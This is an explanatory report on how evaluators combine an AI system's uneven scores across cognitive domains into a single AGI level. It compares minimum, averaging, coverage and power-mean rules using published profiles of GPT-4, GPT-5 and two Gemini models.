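# Rules for turning an uneven AI capability profile into a single level

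## Capability profiles, levels and why a rule is needed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Companies name it as their goal, forecasters try to predict when it will arrive, and policymakers want to know how near it is, so several groups of researchers have proposed ways to measure progress towards it. In most proposals, evaluators first test a system in many domains, such as reasoning or memory, each of which usually covers several tasks. They compare the system's results with those of people and give it one score for each domain. The list of these scores is the system's capability profile.

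Many schemes then give the system a level, which is one grade on an ordered scale running from, say, Emerging through Competent to Expert. To turn a list of ten numbers into one grade, somebody has to choose a procedure, called an aggregation rule.

If a system had the same score in every domain, the choice would hardly matter, because any sensible rule gives the same answer when all the scores agree. Current AI systems are nothing like that. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, work through an example with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest for school students, the model scored about two standard deviations above the human average, or roughly in the top 3% of expert performers. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored one standard deviation below the average, or roughly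 in the bottom 16% of people. (They chose the two tests to illustrate a method and assumed that human scores follow a normal distribution, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The size of the contrast is the point.)

They call this unevenness jaggedness and define it relative to people, who are uneven too. A model is smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, and jagged only to the extent that it departs from that pattern. A weak system that trails people by the same margin everywhere therefore has zero jaggedness. Jaggedness and level are separate quantities, but the more jagged a profile is, the more its level depends on the rule used to calculate it.

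### One profile, three levels

Suppose a system takes tests in five domains, and evaluators record the percentage of skilled adults it outperforms in each: 95, 93, 91, 60 and 20. Suppose also that the scale sets the bar (the score a system must reach) at 50 for Competent and 90 for Expert, and that Emerging is the level below Competent.

One evaluator uses the score in the weakest domain, which is 20, and rates the system Emerging. Another averages the scores, gets 71.8, and rates it Competent. A third requires the system to meet a level's threshold in most domains, taking "most" to mean more than half, and rates it Expert because three of the five scores are above 90.

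The evaluators agree on every score and have made no arithmetical mistakes, but they disagree about what a word like "Expert" should guarantee. The generous reading is reasonable for someone who wants help in the three strong domains, but probably not for someone who plans to give the system whatever work turns up. The third evaluator's answer also depends on what "most" means. If it means four domains out of five, the highest bar the system clears is 50 and the level drops to Competent. If it means all five, the level drops to Emerging.

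There is no agreed convention for combining uneven abilities into a single level. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper on definitions, argues that "human-level intelligence" fails as a definition partly because there is no "agreed-upon aggregation of abilities" and no standard set of tasks. It concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison and not a basis for a theory. That conclusion is stronger than a grading scheme needs, since a scheme can work with partly arbitrary choices as long as its designers write them down, though often they don't. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight meanings that researchers have given "generality", from the variety of tasks a system performs to its success on data it has never seen. They also cite a finding that most papers leave the word undefined even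 where the argument depends on it.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Much of the later work starts from the Levels of AGI scheme, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) set out in *Position*. Meredith Ringel Morris is first author of both this paper and the one on jaggedness. The eight researchers, all at Google DeepMind, first circulated the text in 2023, presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2024 and revised it as late as September 2025.

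The scheme has two dimensions, performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance, which has a six-step scale, is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance.

| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | none |
| 1 | Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
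| 2 | Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso ("Exceptional" in the latest revision) | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | better than every human |

From the Competent level upwards, the comparison group is adults who have the skill. A score for English writing, for instance, compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English, which is a much harder test than comparing it with all adults.

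Generality has two values, narrow and general, so each performance level comes in two versions. A narrow system handles one task or a clearly defined set of tasks. A general one handles a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, is a Superhuman Narrow AI, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was an Emerging AGI. "Levels of AGI" treats Competent AGI as the closest match for most earlier definitions of AGI. It places OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", at the higher Virtuoso level.

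Morris and colleagues write that the scheme specifies "the minimum performance over most tasks needed to achieve a given rating". A hurried reader could take either "minimum" or "most" for the rule. Their worked example clarifies this a little. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks and may do far better on some. They judged that in September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, and so Emerging overall. A minority of strong tasks therefore does not raise the level. It seems to follow that a minority of weak tasks does not lower it, which raises the question of how large that minority may be.

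*Levels of AGI* does not set a threshold: "We hesitate to specify the number or percentage of tasks". It mentions 90% only as an example of a possible rule. It expects the eventual figure to be "a very high percentage", though "it will probably not be 100%", because people also perform inconsistently across tasks and still count as generally intelligent. A few lines earlier, however, it says that a system which passes "the majority of the envisioned AGI benchmark" at some performance level can be assumed, for practical purposes, to have the generality that goes with that level. On a benchmark of a hundred tasks, a bare majority is 51, which is 39 fewer than a 90% rule would require. That difference is large enough for a system to fail in several whole domains.

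The same passage also contains a stricter test for denying a level. To show that a system is not an AGI at a given level, one need only find "tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform". Taken literally, this means a handful of ordinary failures would disqualify a system that passes 95% of the benchmark, so the same system could both qualify for a level and be denied it. A charitable reading reconciles the two tests through the plan for a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks until the remaining failures are "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". Common tasks would then count heavily and odd ones hardly at all, which is sensible, but the scheme includes no procedure for deciding which failures are odd.

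Metacognitive tasks raise a similar difficulty. Metacognition is thinking about thinking, and the authors' examples are learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and modelling what other people know or believe. They call such abilities "key prerequisites for systems to achieve generality" in their principles, and include them in their definition of a general system. In discussing testing, however, they leave open whether there are "some tasks that must always be performed" at certain levels of generality, and give metacognitive tasks as their example. The two statements lead to different gradings. If learning new skills is compulsory, a system that cannot do it is not general, however many other tasks it passes. If it is one task among hundreds, a system can fail it and still count as general.

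Morris and colleagues left these matters open on purpose, because they judged a benchmark too complex to propose themselves and thought it needed views from other organisations and disciplines. As a result, nobody can compute a level from their text alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores rival AGI definitions against a fixed list of criteria, gives the scheme only partial credit for testability because it sets requirements for a future test but includes no test that anyone could run. The paper also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification.

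### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Comparing rules requires a complete profile of a real system, which Google DeepMind's newer framework does not supply. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build a profile over ten mental faculties by testing the system on tasks it cannot have seen, having a large sample of adults do the same tasks, and finding the percentage of people the system outperforms. However, its three example profiles are hypothetical and have no levels attached. One falls below the human median on one or more faculties, one is above the median on all ten, and one reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. A system below the median on one faculty and a system below it on nine would both match the first profile.

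Actual scores come from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, who define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' standard map of human abilities, and give each domain equal weight. Their table awards up to ten points per domain. Multiplying by ten turns the points into percentages of the human mark, and the December 2025 version of the paper then gives these figures:

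| Domain | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems on the spot | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 20 | 40 |
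| Memory storage | keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | recalling stored knowledge fluently and accurately | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | interpreting, reasoning about and producing images and video | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 30 | 30 |

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, and newer systems have overtaken them. This report uses them as its running example because their full profiles are public, so every rule can be applied to the same numbers.

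A score of 100 means that the model solves all the tasks in the domain. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that 100 in every domain describes a "highly proficient" adult who has mastered everything on the list, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. The scores are percentages of the available marks, not percentiles, so a 50 in this table would not automatically meet the 50th-percentile bar for Competent. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning is the total of its sub-test marks and does not mean that it outperforms 70% of people. It gets full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback on one's guesses.

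The zero for memory storage, which GPT-5 shares with GPT-4, stands out because hardly any healthy adult would score zero on tasks like recalling the topic of yesterday's conversation or an address a user mentioned earlier in the day. GPT-4 also scores zero for vision and hearing, because Hendrycks and colleagues credit it with no ability to process images or sound. They average the ten figures into a single AGI Score but recommend publishing the profile alongside it, because a single score can hide a failure as complete as the one in memory storage.

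The paper describes tasks and gives examples, and people judge by hand whether a model can do them, so another team could arrive at somewhat different grades. This matters less for comparing rules than for ranking models, because every rule uses the same grades.

### The families of rules

The rules researchers have proposed differ mainly in compensation, the extent to which a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another.

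Under the minimum rule, the weakest domain sets the level, and improvements anywhere else leave it unchanged. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines a version of this rule in full. Each family of capabilities has its own threshold at each level, and a system holds a level only if it clears the threshold in every family. Its score within a family is its worst result on any of that family's tests. Morris and colleagues lean toward a similar rule in their 2026 paper on jaggedness, where they describe generality as a "general intelligence floor".

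An ordinary average lets a point gained in mathematics offset a point lost in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and uses the power mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. The minimum rule, under which only the lowest score counts, is the limiting case as p approaches minus infinity.

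Under a coverage rule, a system's level is the highest bar it clears on at least a stated share of its domains or tasks. The Levels of AGI paper mentions one possible rule of this kind, a 90% requirement, but declines to adopt it. The margin by which a system clears or misses a bar makes no difference, so a near miss counts the same as a zero.

A breadth threshold sets how many domains, or what variety of domains, a system must pass before it counts as general. It can make some domains compulsory, as a strict reading of the metacognition requirement would. It can also have several cut-offs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised Levels of AGI in 2025 for treating generality as a choice between narrow and general. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has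 mastered. The highest degree covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks in every domain.

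## Preparing the scores

All of these rules need a finished profile. To produce one, evaluators have to choose which domains to list, how to combine the tests inside each domain, and which people to compare the system with. Any of these choices can change the final level, even if the aggregation rule stays the same.

### Which domains to list

In their paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list: cognitive abilities, practical skills, and the ways people use AI systems.

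Scores can be grouped under cognitive abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception. Psychologists' standard lists have about ten to twenty of these, few enough to take in at a glance but enough to show where a system is strong and weak. Because the lists come from research on people, evaluators have less freedom to pick abilities that flatter a particular system. But nobody has yet shown that an AI system that does well on a memory test will also remember what it needs to in an office. A list of human abilities could also lead evaluators to miss useful skills that people don't have.

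Practical skills, such as writing, coding or dealing with people, matter more to someone deciding whether to use a system for a job, and many existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already measure them. But Morris and colleagues count 232 work activities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and about 14,000 skills in ESCO, its European counterpart. Evaluators can test only a selection, and it is hard to justify one selection over another. The list of skills may also go out of date as schools and employers adapt to AI.

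Evaluators could instead base their domains on what usage records show people commonly ask AI systems to do. This would suit policymakers, who care about economic effects. But the value of a task changes with time and place, and the records only cover past use. They probably also make the systems look more capable than they are, since people soon stop asking a system for things it does badly.

The length of the list affects some rules much more than others. On a list of 14,000 skills, a system will almost certainly fail at least one completely, so the minimum rule would put every system (and every person) at the bottom of the scale. An average over the same list has the opposite problem, because a complete failure at one skill lowers it by less than a hundredth of a point.

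Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. each list ten cognitive abilities, but they divide cognition differently. Burnell et al. list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others.

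The differences between the two schemes affect scores. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat vision and hearing as separate domains, so a system that handles only text loses at least 20 points out of 100. Burnell's team puts all the senses under perception and notes that a system may not need every one of them to behave intelligently. Social skill is one of the ten faculties on Burnell's list, while Hendrycks's scheme splits it among three domains, with common sense under knowledge, reading facial expressions under vision, and working out what other people believe under reasoning. Speed is a full domain in Hendrycks's scheme, and removing it would raise GPT-5's average from 57 to 60. Burnell's team also wants testers to measure speed, but keeps it off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Image generation earns up to 3 of the 10 points for vision in Hendrycks's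 scheme, while Burnell's team gives it as an example of an ability that people lack.

Psychologists still disagree about how to divide up human abilities, and Burnell's team presents its list as a starting point, so there is no neutral grouping. The choice of grouping also changes the results. For example, the Burnell list counts knowledge of the world as a kind of memory. If evaluators did the same with GPT-5's profile and merged knowledge (90), memory storage (0) and memory retrieval (40) into one domain, the merged score would be 43 and the zero would no longer appear.

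The table shows GPT-5's mean and minimum under several groupings of the same results. Each split follows sub-tests that Hendrycks and colleagues already use.

| Grouping of GPT-5's results | Domains | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 57 | 0 |
| Knowledge, storage and retrieval merged | 8 | 60 | 30 |
| The same merger, with vision split into its four sub-tests | 11 | 51 | 0 |
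| As published, with mathematics split into its five sub-tests | 14 | 69 | 0 |
| As published, with speed split into its ten sub-tests | 19 | 44 | 0 |

Splitting a domain into separately scored parts pulls an equal-weight mean towards that domain's score. GPT-5 has full marks in all five parts of mathematics, so listing them separately adds four scores of 100 and raises the mean. Speed has ten parts, of which GPT-5 passes three and fails seven, so splitting it lowers the mean. Evaluators can cancel this effect by making the parts share the original domain's weight, which brings the mean back to 57.

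No such correction exists for the minimum. Splitting a domain lowers the minimum or leaves it unchanged, and averaging domains together raises it or leaves it unchanged. Anyone who bases the level on the weakest domain therefore has to decide how narrow a weakness can be and still count.

A domain can also be missing because nobody has a good test for it. Burnell and colleagues say the gaps in testing are largest for five of their ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google ran a public competition for new tests in March and April 2026, with $200,000 in prizes, to help fill these gaps. An untested domain usually drops out of the calculation, which helps the system if it would have scored badly there. If memory storage were left out, GPT-5's mean would be 63 and its minimum 30.

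Fourati makes a similar point about 17 public benchmarks that he combines with his own averaging method. They cover mathematics, coding, images, long documents and more. He warns that if a set leaves out abilities such as continual learning or long-term memory, the combined score describes performance only on what the set includes and should not be read as a fraction of AGI.

### Combining the tests inside a domain

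Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten domains 10% of the total "to prioritize breadth". They are open about how much depends on this and call their weights "one of many possible configurations". Two other configurations show how much. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40%, it would rise to 74. Someone who thinks an assistant without lasting memory is close to useless could defend the lower figure, and someone who mostly wants help with schoolwork could defend the higher one. (The minimum stays at zero either way, since it ignores weights.)

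The sub-tests within each domain are also weighted, but these weights get much less attention. In reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and working out other people's beliefs are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. Planning therefore makes up 1% of the total score, a third as much as generating images and video. Fourati considers the low weight on adaptive planning debatable and suspects that some sub-tests overlap in what they measure.

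The larger problem is that a domain score is itself an average, so it can conceal a zero in the same way that the overall score can. GPT-5 gets 70 for reasoning with nothing at all for adaptation. In an appendix, Fourati recalculates every domain in four ways. He uses ordinary averages and geometric means, which multiply scores together instead of adding them, and he computes each with and without the sub-test weights. With a true zero any geometric mean is zero, so he replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks to keep the calculation going. These are his results for the GPT-5 domains with a partial score and at least one failed sub-test:

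| Domain | Failed sub-tests | Weighted mean | Unweighted mean | Weighted geometric mean | Unweighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1 of 5 | 70 | 70 | 19 | 5.5 |
| Working memory | 1 of 4 | 40 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Memory retrieval | 1 of 2 | 40 | 34 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Vision | 2 of 4 | 40 | 29 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hearing | 3 of 5 | 60 | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed | 7 of 10 | 30 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

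He concludes that the published domain scores are probably inflated. But the figures of 19 and 5.5 for reasoning depend heavily on his choice to replace zeros with a millionth. If he had used a hundredth of full marks, which seems just as reasonable, the same formulas would give 48 and 35. If he had left the zeros in, both would give 0. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence about GPT-5's reasoning, and the column of failed sub-tests is more informative. In six domains with respectable-looking scores, GPT-5 completely fails at least one sub-test. It also fails everything in memory storage, which brings the total to seven domains out of ten.

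Whether these failures should matter depends on what they are. In hearing, GPT-5 fails on phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement, but many intelligent people can't keep a beat. In memory retrieval, it gets no marks for avoiding hallucinations (confidently stating things that are false), and hallucinating is a serious fault in almost any job. An unweighted geometric mean treats failures at rhythm and accuracy as equally disqualifying, while an ordinary average lets the other scores mask either one. The published marks are also coarse. Hendrycks's team awards whole points, so a sub-test worth one point, such as adaptation, is pass or fail, and a model that can almost do it scores the same as one that can't do it at all.

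The choice of questions matters as much as the weights. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics on a scale that stops at the level of a highly proficient adult. GPT-5.1, its successor from late 2025, got 94% on the AIME 2025 school contest and 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder contest problems. Both are among the 17 benchmarks that Fourati used. Mathematics could be GPT-5.1's best domain or its worst, depending on which problems the evaluators choose.

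Once the questions are fixed, evaluators have to decide what counts as getting one right. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a benchmark from November 2026 with 544 easy questions about text and pictures, grouped into 136 families of four variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When the testers instead gave credit only for families in which a model got all four variants right on repeated attempts, the same five models averaged 85.6%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest of these scores, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

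All five also scored 100% on a more lenient family measure, which by the usual convention needs only one success in several attempts. The same models have scores of 100, about 97 and about 86 on the same questions, and each could go into a profile under the same heading. If a person will check the answers, the single-try figure is probably the fairest. For an agent that works unsupervised, the strict figure is better because small error rates add up. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors occurring at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

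This benchmark also shows how hard it is to test one ability at a time. It covers 20 basic capabilities, including counting and reading, but according to Rojas, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects in a picture. If a model miscounts the blocks on a table, the evaluators have to decide whether the error was in counting or in perception.

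Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their domains overlap. Understanding a film, for example, takes vision, hearing and working memory, and recognising an image takes knowledge as well as vision. A single weakness can therefore lower a system's score in several domains. GPT-5's trouble with images lowers its scores in vision, speed and working memory, where 4 of the 10 points are for visual tasks. Weighting the domains equally can therefore weight the underlying abilities quite unequally. The Burnell list also overlaps, by design, because its composite faculties reuse the basic ones.

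### Which people to compare with

A score of 70% on a test means little until we know how people do on it. The comparison group could be all adults, adults with some schooling, adults who have the skill being tested, or experts.

Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education (a high-school diploma in the US). They want a broad sample because human abilities vary widely, and they require schooling because many real tasks need knowledge that people usually learn through formal education. Hendrycks and colleagues compare systems with a well-educated adult, but they describe what such a person can do instead of testing a sample of people, so their scores aren't percentiles. The Levels of AGI scheme uses skilled adults. Morris and colleagues leave open the choice between a typical adult and an expert. They note that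 data on typical adults may be easier to get, while experts are the more useful comparison where safety or jobs are at stake. For judging whether a model's coding skills pose a cybersecurity risk, a comparison with expert programmers is more useful than one with the average person.

The choice of comparison group can move a system by more than one level. Suppose one adult in ten has a certain skill, and a system outperforms 30% of those who have it and everyone who lacks it. The system is at the 30th percentile of skilled adults, which is below Competent, but at the 93rd percentile of all adults, which is Expert.

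The way testers collect the human results matters as well. In the protocol that Burnell's team proposes, people work under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. Besides being new to the system, the tasks have to meet several requirements:

- Each task targets a specific ability, so that testers can trace a failure to its cause.
- An independent third party checks both the tasks and the results.
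- The tasks range from ones that are easy for people but hard for AI to ones that stretch the most capable people.
- Each faculty has tasks in several formats, since a system may do well or badly just because of the way a question is set out.

The top of the resulting percentile scale is harder to measure than the middle because a sample of a thousand people has only ten above the 99th percentile. The Burnell paper uses the 99th percentile for its strongest profile. It mentions that beating the best person in the sample would be a stricter test, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. No sample can establish that a system has reached the Superhuman level, which requires it to be better than every human.

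### The model alone or the whole system

Evaluators also need to define the AI system in the comparison. They can test a language model alone or a full commercial product, which combines the model with instructions, search, a calculator, perhaps a notebook and other software that connects them.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their products work internally, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a test of the bare model wouldn't show how the product behaves in use. They admit that the results can look strange, because the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of historical knowledge also becomes a test of web search if the system can look things up. They argue that, at the very least, the people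 in the comparison group should have the same tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues are much more suspicious of tools. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses one strength to make up for a weakness. For example, developers let a model reread a very long record of the conversation because it has no lasting memory, or attach a search engine because its recall is unreliable. In their view, these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and it stops working when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated context.

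Burnell's team disagrees on principle, holding that testers should measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. Suppose GPT-5 had a note-taking tool that would earn it half marks for memory storage. Evaluators who accept the tool would raise its mean from 57 to 62 and its minimum from 0 to 30, while those who regard it as a contortion would change neither. A test can settle the practical objection about weeks of context by including tasks that last for weeks. If the system passes those with its notebook, there seems to be little reason to count the mechanism against it.

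A product may also have different profiles in different settings. Hendrycks's team tested GPT-5 in its automatic mode and observed that it often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. A slower setting may well earn more marks for reasoning and fewer for speed.

### Putting scores on one scale

Raw scores from different tests, such as a contest mark out of 15 and a percentage of puzzles solved, have to go onto a common scale before anybody can combine them. There are two usual ways to do this.

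A percentile is the share of the comparison group that the system outperforms. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the system is above or below the group's average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the system's score, μ is the human average, and σ is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. A z-score of 0 is the human average, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. If people's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), each z-score corresponds to one percentile, so a z-score of 1 is the 84th percentile and 2.3 is about the 99th.

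Percentiles cannot go above 100, but z-scores have no upper limit. This matters because AI systems are sometimes far ahead of people, and on a task that no human can do at all, the z-score can be infinite. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest clipping, which means replacing any z-score above a limit C with C, and any below −C with −C. They use C = 3 as an example but concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. To make it less arbitrary, they suggest tying it to a human landmark such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1). They also mention an alternative that measures spread by the median distance from the median, which makes extreme scores less influential.

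The clipping limit controls how much a great strength can make up for a weakness. If a system has a z-score of 10 in one domain and −1 in another, its average without clipping is 4.5, far above the 99th percentile. With a limit of 3 the average is 1, at the 84th percentile, and with a limit of 2.3 it is 0.65, at the 74th. Averaging the two percentiles instead of the z-scores gives 58. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell that clipping lowered the system from Virtuoso to Competent.

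A more elaborate option is an item-response model, which psychologists use to score exams. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is, so that a hard question counts for more than an easy one. Burnell and colleagues think this could give more robust scores within each faculty than adding up the results. One possible weakness is that a simple version of the model assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone, which jagged systems violate because they often fail questions that people find easy.

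### A worked example with two Gemini models

Morris and colleagues apply the z-score method to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, using the mathematics contest AIME 2025 and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The human average is 6.24 out of 15 points on the contest, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 on the contest, so its z-score is (14.25 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.29. It solved 75% of the puzzles, for a z-score of (75 − 64.2) / 22.8 = 0.47.

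The table below adds percentiles to the published figures, on the assumption of a normal distribution.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, points out of 15 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| z-score | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| percentile | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| ARC-AGI-1, share of puzzles solved | 41% | 75% |
| z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| percentile | 15.4 | 68.1 |
| Average of the two z-scores | 0.49 | 1.38 |
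| percentile of that average | 68.8 | 91.6 |
| Average of the two percentiles | 56.5 | 83.5 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

We can apply the bars from the Levels of AGI scheme, which are the 50th percentile for Competent and the 90th for Expert, though the Google researchers don't do this themselves. If we average Gemini 3 Pro's z-scores and then convert the result to a percentile, we get roughly the 92nd, which is Expert. If we convert each z-score first and then average, we get 83.5, which is Competent. Both calculations take an ordinary average of the same two results and differ only in the order of the steps.

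The gap arises because the same change in z-score moves the percentile less near the top of the scale. Raising a z-score by 0.3 adds only about one percentile point for a model at 1.99, but about ten for a model at 0.47. Averaging z-scores therefore rewards further gains in a domain where the system already excels, while averaging percentiles mostly rewards improving the weaker one. Taking the minimum avoids the problem when the comparison groups are alike, because the weakest domain is then the same on either scale. Gemini 3 Pro's weakest domain is at the 68th percentile.

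The 92nd percentile corresponds to a z-score of 1.38 on a single test, but the model's 1.38 is an average over two. Fewer people reach a high average than reach the same score on one test, because people who are outstanding at one thing are often less outstanding at another. An average of 1.38 would beat about 97% of people if the two abilities were unrelated, and about 94% if they had a correlation of 0.5. Fourati notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, so the second figure is probably closer for most pairs of domains. Calculating the same average for every person in the sample would give the model's percentile directly, but this requires the same people to take all the tests.

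In this example, the two benchmarks use different human baselines. AIME is compared with what the Google researchers call an expert average, based on people who take a selective mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1 with an average for people in general. The two z-scores are distances from different starting points, so neither average has a clear meaning as a level. The researchers offer the figures only as an illustration.

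They also use the example to calculate a jaggedness index, J, which is the standard deviation of a system's own clipped z-scores:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the score on task i, and z̄ is the average of the scores. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 1.99 and −1.02, J is 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is 0.91. The newer model is smoother because it improved by about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles and by only 0.3 in mathematics. The index ranges from 0 to C and is meaningful only alongside a measure of level. A system with an average z-score of 1.38 and an index of 0.91 has a less even profile than one with the same average and an index of 0.

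Part of the smoothing comes from the tests, however. A perfect AIME score has a z-score of 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro had little room left to improve there. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 has a z-score of only 1.57, around the 94th percentile. A model with perfect scores on both tests would average about 2.04, the 98th percentile, which is too low to reach Virtuoso. It would still have a jaggedness index of 0.47. The normal distribution also fits poorly at the bottom, since it implies that nearly 4% of contest-takers score below zero.

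### How sure the scores are

Burnell and colleagues want every score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, and they list three main sources. First, the tasks may be poor or too similar. Second, the tasks may not isolate the ability they are meant to measure, or the system may have seen the answers. Third, AI systems give different answers to the same question on different occasions, especially on long tasks with many steps.

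Repeating the test partly deals with the last of these. Rojas reports that the testers for Humanity's First Exam calculated confidence intervals by redrawing their sample of question families 10,000 times. They redrew whole families because the four variants of a question are too similar to count as independent evidence. Repetition can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, though. A narrow interval around a "counting" score is little help if the model's real problem is with seeing.

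Uncertainty matters most when a score is close to a bar. In the Gemini example, the average of the z-scores puts Gemini 3 Pro only 1.6 percentile points above the bar for Expert. If it had solved 70% of the visual puzzles instead of 75%, the same calculation would have put it at Competent.

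## Averaging the domains

The simplest way to turn a finished profile into one number is to add up the domain scores and divide by the number of domains. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate their AGI Score this way. GPT-5's ten scores add up to 570, so its AGI Score is 57%. GPT-4's add up to 270, which gives 27%. (An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and some of the calculations below start from that figure.)

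The 30-point rise between the two models came from seven domains, while scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. The total could have risen by the same amount if those three had improved and some of the others had not.

Averaging lets a gain in one domain fully offset an equal loss in another, however low the second score already is. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with an AGI Score of 90% and a zero for memory storage would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". To reach 90% with that zero, the system would need perfect scores in the other nine domains.

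Because no domain score can exceed 100, high scores can do less to offset low ones as the average approaches 100. If ten domains average 95, the weakest must score at least 50, and if they average 99, it must score at least 90. An average of 100 requires full marks in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%, and at that threshold averaging is exactly as strict as a minimum rule. The choice to average therefore matters only for partial scores, which are all that any system has so far and are what people quote when they say how close AGI is.

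The paper also compares a mind to an engine whose weakest components ultimately limit its power. That is hard to reconcile with adding up the domain scores, because a car with a perfect gearbox but no fuel pump does not run. The comparison suggests a stricter rule than a sum, though the paper does say it provides the total "for convenience".

### Power means

Fourati replaces the ordinary average with the power mean:

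Mₚ = [ (1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

Here n is the number of domains, sᵢ is the score in domain i, and p is an exponent that the evaluator chooses. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. It is undefined at p = 0, because 1/p would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores), so the geometric mean is used for p = 0.

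Two imaginary systems show what p does. One scores 90 and 10 in two domains, and the other scores 50 in both.

| p | Name | Scores of 90 and 10 | Scores of 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary mean | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 30 | 50 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 18 | 50 |
| approaching −∞ | minimum | 10 | 50 |

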